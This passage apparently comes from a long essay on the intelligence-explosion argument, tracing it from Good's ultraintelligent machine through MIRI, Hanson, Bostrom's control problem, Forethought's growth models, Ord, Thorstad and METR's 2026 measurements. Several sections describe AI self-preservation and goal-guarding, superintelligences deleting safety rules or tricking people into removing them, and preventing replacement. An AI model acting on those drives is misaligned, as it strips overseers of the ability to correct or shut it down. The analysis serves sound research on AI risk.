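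MIRI's papers define intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. Yudkowsky explains that "cross-domain" excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which can steer a game towards a win but optimizes in only one domain, and that "efficient" excludes natural selection, which optimizes across many domains but very inefficiently. Good had defined his ultraintelligent machine by comparison with "any man however clever", while this definition does not mention humans, so it applies just as well to a mind that works nothing like ours. But nobody knows how to measure intelligence in this sense. Yudkowsky also thought it might be the wrong definition for studying an intelligence explosion, since it doesn't correspond very directly to anything in the historical record.

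The chapter lists seven advantages that an AI could have over a brain:

- It could use far more computing hardware than fits in a skull.
- Its parts could communicate faster than neurons do.
- It could carry out many more steps one after another in the same time.
- People, or the AI itself, could copy it.
- They could also edit it.
- Its copies could share the same goals and work together.
- It could reason more rationally than humans do.

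This list helps to fill the gap that Good left between human-level AI and his ultraintelligent machine. For example, copying an AI takes no cleverness, so anyone with one human-level AI and enough computers can have a large research staff before any machine has redesigned itself.

Muehlhauser and Salamon then explain why an AI would want to improve itself. Following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, they argue that almost any final goal gives an AI the same few instrumental goals, which it pursues in order to achieve the final one. It will want to survive, keep its present goals, acquire resources and become more intelligent. So once an AI is better than humans at designing AI, it has a reason to improve itself.

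That seems to answer the story Good had read, in which a machine would not design a better one because it wanted to keep its job. But the machine in the story has an instrumental goal too. An AI that wants to keep its goals has a good reason not to build a more powerful successor until it knows how to give the successor the same goals. If that is a hard problem, the AI might delay improving itself, or at least do it slowly.

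The third claim follows from the same instrumental goals. We would have nothing to bargain with, because a superintelligence could produce by itself, and more effectively, anything we might offer it. Even without hating us, it might destroy what humans value while pursuing something else, unless someone had specifically programmed it to preserve those things.

A useful footnote in the chapter shows that each further step of automation speeds up research more as less human work remains. If a project takes 100 days and machines can do any automated part in almost no time, automating 50 per cent of the work leaves 50 days. Automating one more per cent leaves 49, a saving of only 2 per cent. But with 98 per cent automated, 2 days remain, and automating one more per cent halves that to one day.

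On this arithmetic, most of the acceleration comes at the very end, so steady progress in automation could look unimpressive for years and then suddenly matter a great deal. It also means that if 1 per cent of the work still takes as long as before, the project can't go more than 100 times faster, however clever the machines are. The experiments that Good thought necessary for designing the first machine are an obvious candidate for that last 1 per cent.

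### Hanson on "value totalitarians"

Hanson (2012) argued in his published comment on the chapter that Muehlhauser and Salamon's fears had little to do with AI, though he did not dispute their technical arguments. In his view, change has been speeding up throughout history, so people increasingly live to see descendants who are more powerful than they are and have different values. He illustrated this by taking a passage about machines from the chapter and replacing the machines with "descendants".

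Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted an AI with a transparent design and clearly defined goals, and they wanted the world to slow down until someone knew how to build it. They were seeking much more control over their successors' values than parents have had over their children's. Hanson called people with this aim "value totalitarians", who would sacrifice growth for total control over what their descendants care about. He doubted that the plan was feasible, because transparent AI would have to be among the earliest and most efficient kinds, and either every team would have to choose good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others.

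The comparison with children is weak. Children resemble their parents in many ways before anyone teaches them anything, and even a rebellious generation doesn't usually want to exterminate the previous one. An AI may start with nothing in common with us. The person who later reposted Hanson's comment also observed that you can call a computer virus your descendant without owing it the freedom to choose its own values.

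Hanson's practical objection has held up much better. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn from data, and they have no clear place to write in a goal.

### Yudkowsky's reactor

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats Good's assertion as a research problem. After quoting Good's paragraph, Yudkowsky notes that "Many have since gone on to question Good's unquestionable." The unknown is the size of what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence you gain by using intelligence to improve it. He announced the report as a "hopefully more coherent successor" to his debate with Hanson.

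Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in 2008. He now added a detail that changes what the comparison implies. The important number in a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, k was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes, so it doubled fourteen times and grew about 16,000-fold.

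The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, when fission products break down. With only the "prompt" neutrons, which come straight from the fission, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So k determines whether growth continues, and the time between rounds determines how fast. For an AI, better code is like a prompt neutron because the AI can use it immediately, while a new chip factory is more like a delayed neutron. Yudkowsky points out that an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, if you can keep reinvesting. The hourly return compounds to about 6,300-fold over the year.

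He then describes three cases. In the table, an AI begins with an improvement of size 100, and each improvement leads to another k times as large. The values of k are illustrative, though 2.3 is roughly the figure Yudkowsky gives for a nuclear weapon.

| Yudkowsky's name | k | First five improvements | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence fizzle | 0.8 | 100, 80, 64, 51, 41 | 11 |
| Intelligence combustion | 1.02 | 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 | 122 |
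| Intelligence explosion | 2.3 | 100, 230, 529, 1,217, 2,798 | about 414,000 |

The case for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. An AI that spends work w on improving itself might get back only log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 100 and natural logarithms, the results are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so reinvesting adds almost nothing. People could then build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but a million of them would not do much more than one, and they might not be worth the money.

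In the combustion scenario, AIs gradually take over the work of a world economy that already reinvests its gains. Growth speeds up enormously, but no single AI matters much. This is roughly Hanson's position, although Yudkowsky says Hanson had not confirmed this.

Yudkowsky argued for the explosion, in which k is far above 1 and the AI doesn't have to wait for new factories. His main evidence was still that human evolution showed no sign of diminishing returns.

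### Which returns matter

Computer chess offered evidence for both sides. Exponentially more computing power produces only steady gains in a chess program's rating, as one would expect if an intelligence explosion fizzled out. But chess programs had recently improved much faster than their hardware, and an AI that can improve its own algorithms would benefit from such software gains.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was counting the least valuable kind of investment. Hanson modeled the future as an economy full of copied human minds, which amounts to adding workers. Yudkowsky expected larger or faster minds to beat more minds, and better-designed minds to beat both. He noted that Garry Kasparov once beat "the World", a huge team of players, at chess, and that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson responded to a draft by saying that leaving something out of a model doesn't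 mean you think it is negligible. A reader pointed to the CERN laboratory, where thousands of people produce results that no small team could. AI research could also be a problem where adding people helps.

Yudkowsky also compared his objection to extending historical trends to an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas had argued that an observed pattern can break when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. When the US Federal Reserve accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship between inflation and unemployment shifted. Yudkowsky thought growth trends would break in the same way once AIs were doing the research. He wanted "microfoundations", a model of the causes underneath the trend.

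That's a sound reason to distrust the old curves, but it doesn't provide a new curve. Yudkowsky admitted that his own model made only vague qualitative predictions, and proposed that economists write down possible return curves and test them against history. Forty-eight years after Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine, nobody at MIRI had derived that result, and Yudkowsky was fairly open about this.

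Yudkowsky partly conceded to Hanson on whether one project would get far ahead of the others. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared improvements, and this persuaded him that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a single winner, mainly because he expected very high returns. He reasoned that if some trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, the second-placed project was unlikely to find it in the same five seconds.

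Yudkowsky thought an ultraintelligent machine, Good's starting point, would be sufficient for an explosion but far more than necessary. A machine might be good enough at computer science to start one but bad at charming people. Natural selection had produced human intelligence without being able to write a paper or plan ahead. His rough guess was that an explosion would need much more than a program that optimizes other programs, but significantly less than a fast, parallel John von Neumann. This lower threshold makes the explosion easier to start, but it gives up the best part of Good's argument. A machine that does not surpass everyone at everything is not better at designing machines by definition, so someone has to show that it is.

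### Control without docility

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make ..." Yudkowsky, Chalmers and MIRI, in its FAQ, all quote the sentence with a full stop after "make" and don't mark the cut.

Yudkowsky had a substantive reason to omit the proviso. If an AI improves quickly, people will not be able to restrain or punish it for long, so the future depends mostly on the goals of the first such AI. He added three theses. A highly intelligent mind can have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Human values are too complicated to reduce to an instruction such as "make humans happy" (complexity of value). Most goals lead an AI to seek matter and energy that humans need (instrumental convergence). Together they imply that people have to get an AI's goals right before it starts to improve quickly.

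In the FAQ, MIRI applies the same reasoning to rules and filters that block harmful actions. These safeguards rely on human ingenuity to constrain a superintelligence, which could delete the rule, build another machine without it, or trick people into removing it.

Yudkowsky's plan is better than trusting a machine's advice about how to control it, but much harder to carry out. The docility proviso would let people build the machine first and ask it for help afterwards, whereas Yudkowsky's plan requires them to solve the problem beforehand. He claimed only that a solution should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice".

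## Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and the growth models since

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes Good's 1965 passage through to the end, including the docility proviso that MIRI kept cutting, and credits Good as perhaps the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom uses the passage to argue that AI is unlikely to stop at the human level, which he compares to a station that a train may pass without slowing down.

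Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Hanson, Chalmers and Salamon for discussions, and Muehlhauser for detailed comments. Any agreement between the book and MIRI therefore provides little independent check on the argument.

Right after quoting Good, Bostrom complains that the pioneers of AI expected human-level machines soon but mostly never considered what would come next, and gave no serious thought to the risk. Turing and Good were exceptions, since Turing warned of machines taking control in 1951 and Good spoke of extermination at IBM in 1958. But the complaint seems fair when applied to the founders of the field. Bostrom quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where many of them met. Its aims included machines that "improve themselves", which is part of Good's loop.

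Bostrom also drops the word "singularity", which he thinks has picked up too many meanings. He relies little on growth trends like Hanson's, so his case depends on the mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

### From docility to the control problem

The book opens with a fable. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to build their nests and give them advice. One sparrow thinks they should learn how to tame an owl first. The others answer that taming sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding the egg.

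Good's proviso closely resembles the flock's plan, and Bostrom dedicates the book to the sparrow who objected. He calls the question of how to control a superintelligence the "control problem", and thinks we will probably get only one attempt, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences. He writes in the preface that the control problem is probably "the last challenge we will ever face", which sounds like an echo of Good's "last invention".

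Bostrom divides the possible solutions into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by confining it or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes its goals. One form, indirect normativity, gives the machine a procedure for working out the right values instead of a list of them. This resembles Good's 1982 idea of asking the machine to solve the problems of ethics, except that people have to get the procedure right before the machine becomes powerful.

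### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom replaces Good's "unquestionably" with an equation:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence and t is time. O is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point where the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined.

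Suppose first that recalcitrance is a constant, k, and that the system does all its own design work, so that O equals I. Then

dI/dt = I/k,

which gives I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. A system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, but it also has twice as far to go to its next doubling. If k is 10.8 months, every doubling takes 7.5 months.

In Bostrom's other case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supposes that before the crossover, people apply constant effort and the system's intelligence doubles every 18 months. Going from 4 to 8 then takes as long as going from 1 to 2, for four times the gain, so each unit must take less effort. Recalcitrance is therefore inversely proportional to intelligence, or 1/I.

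Now call the outside effort 1, and suppose that the system also contributes 1 at the crossover. Total effort is 2, so the system is improving at a pace that would double it in 9 months instead of 18. By the time it has doubled, it contributes 2, total effort is 3, and the pace is one doubling in 6 months. The first doubling therefore takes between 6 and 9 months, and the exact figure is 7.5. Later ones get shorter:

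| Doubling after the crossover | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Second | 7.5 months | 4.7 months |
| Third | 7.5 months | 2.7 months |
| Fourth | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |

In the right-hand column, the first four doublings take 16.4 months, and infinitely many more follow before month 18. Bostrom does not expect infinitely many doublings, because physical limits would intervene. He offers both cases only as illustrations.

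The equation doesn't predict much until you estimate the values that go into it. Recalcitrance is defined as the effort needed per unit of progress, so the equation is true in roughly the way that time equals distance divided by speed. Bostrom's main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are "overhangs", or resources already available for the first human-level AI to use. Such an AI could, for instance, run on many more computers or read the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks.

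The reading example fits today's language models poorly, because they learn from enormous amounts of text from the start and so have used up much of that overhang well before any takeoff. Bostrom did say that this overhang requires an AI that reaches human level without having already learned from such material. He was also more cautious than Good overall. He thought a fast or medium takeoff was more likely, but he could not rule out a slow one.

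Bostrom has a better argument than Yudkowsky had in 2008 for why one project might pull ahead. He looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the runner-up was between 1 and 60 months behind. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would be over before a rival that far behind had begun. Even a slower takeoff could leave a large gap. Suppose it takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader would reach strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reached the crossover. The argument still assumes that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work, an assumption Hanson had objected to.

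### Forethought's three loops

Later models try to estimate the numbers that Bostrom left open. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, start from Good's paragraph, once again with a full stop after "make" and no proviso. Their research group, Forethought, splits his loop into three:

- In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other code. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months.
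- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories. Producing enough of them takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which takes years.

The software loop could produce an explosion on its own. If it is too weak, the first two loops together might produce one, or all three might. Davidson and colleagues call an explosion driven by all three loops a "full-stack" explosion.

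Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling in efficiency will probably take more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If it takes less than twice as much, it arrives sooner than the last one did and progress accelerates; if it takes more, progress slows down. Acceleration therefore requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency.

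Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of software for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of software then needs about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the second takes 89 and the tenth takes 35. The range around that estimate is 0.4 to 3.6. With the same first doubling, the second and third take 283 and 800 days at 0.4, and 61 and 37 days at 3.6.

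That range includes both a stall and a rapid explosion. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50 per cent, whereas Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Their estimate rises to about 75 per cent with chip technology and 90 per cent with all three loops. These figures exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

### How long one round takes

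These models usually treat improvement as continuous, although AI developers improve their systems in rounds. The philosopher Toby Ord examines what difference this makes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He takes the idea of recursive self-improvement from Good and the term from Yudkowsky, and notes that Good only implies that the design step repeats.

A system that starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to the square of its level becomes infinite at time 1. If it instead adds the square of its level once per round, it goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and passes three million in the next round. With three-month rounds, that takes 15 months. The level rises very quickly but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that growth in rounds can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough.

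If the rounds do shorten that fast, the size of the gains hardly matters. In Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity", each round took half as long as the last, so infinitely many fitted into four years. Even if each round added only the same fixed amount, the total would become infinite. Ord finds the same kind of reasoning in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

Ord doubts that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He finds it quite plausible that growth would speed up while AI replaces slow human work, then continue at a fast exponential rate and eventually level off. That is less dramatic than Bostrom's second case, but even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

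Ord also concludes that measuring progress over a short period can't settle whether growth will run away, because that depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress. Returns that look strong now are some evidence for an explosion, but returns could weaken or strengthen later.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the growth assumptions are implausible and that their defenders have done little to support them. Chalmers, for example, supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. As Thorstad says, this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many rounds of improvement.

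Thorstad also warns against extending steep curves. In a well-known model from 1960, world population reaches infinity in 2026, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday 13 November. That day has passed, and population growth began to slow decades before it.

Thorstad's main evidence is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace rose eighteen-fold. He uses this figure against Bostrom, who had supposed that constant effort would produce steady doublings.

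This is an error in Bostrom's illustration, but it matters less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, chip performance doubled about 21 times over that period. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of performance, which is also the figure that Davidson and colleagues give for chips. They and Thorstad describe the same history, but Thorstad emphasises that progress came to require eighteen times as much effort, while Davidson and colleagues emphasise that performance rose far more than effort did. With the corrected figure in Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance falls more slowly than he assumed, but growth still runs to infinity.

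Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence may grow more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, and he cites the same pattern in Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Transistor counts in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If machines get better at designing machines that slowly, Bostrom's equation doesn't give even exponential growth.

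Ord shows that part of this depends on the choice of scale. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's odds of winning, so progress that is linear in ratings is exponential in odds. More importantly, Forethought's condition doesn't require each AI to become cleverer, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, however intelligent each one is.

That reply works, but it concerns a somewhat different subject. Ord himself says that a model of this kind describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. The machines in it mainly make themselves more efficient to run, rather than designing better machines as Good's did. A vast number of good researchers could still transform the world, but that would be closer to Hanson's economy of copied minds than to Good's machine that leaves everyone "far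 behind".

### The shortage of computing power

AI researchers also need to test their ideas, which usually means training a model. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. However fast they think, waiting for experiments limits how fast the project can go, as in Muehlhauser and Salamon's arithmetic on automation. Thorstad argues more generally that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. This objection applies to the simplest efficiency model that Ord describes, because in that model computing power is used only to run researchers, not experiments.

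This objection has some decent replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers waste fewer of them. This helps most if small experiments reveal what will work in large models. If the important ideas can only be tested at full scale, the shortage of computing power remains. The other two loops, in which AI designs or builds chips, could then relieve it. But each cycle of those loops takes many months or years, so people would have much more warning of an explosion that depended on them.

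### What METR measured in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published two sets of results relevant to Good's premises. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested whether models can do the kinds of work that AI research requires, which bears on Good's starting point, the ultraintelligent machine. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks models can complete is still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

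The growth rate looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But Ord points out that the time horizon could go to infinity without an intelligence explosion, because that would only mean a model had become perfectly reliable at that kind of task.

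The other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes closer to Good's loop. A small team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up AI development at one of the leading companies. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an imminent shortage of computing power.

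This evidence bears on the step Good did not argue for, from one better machine to a continuing series of them. It shows AI helping to build better AI, but people still took part in every round, so METR did not measure a closed loop in either study. The speed-up is also uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

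A doubled pace only superficially resembles Bostrom's crossover, where the system contributes as much effort as everyone else and total effort doubles. Bostrom's equation adds human and machine effort as if either could do the work alone. If Anthropic's staff left, its models would probably not carry on at half the present speed, because somebody would still have to decide which results to trust and what to try next. Bostrom also required the system to dominate across all significant kinds of improvement, and the useless evaluations suggest that models had not reached that point. Outsiders can't examine the case much more closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
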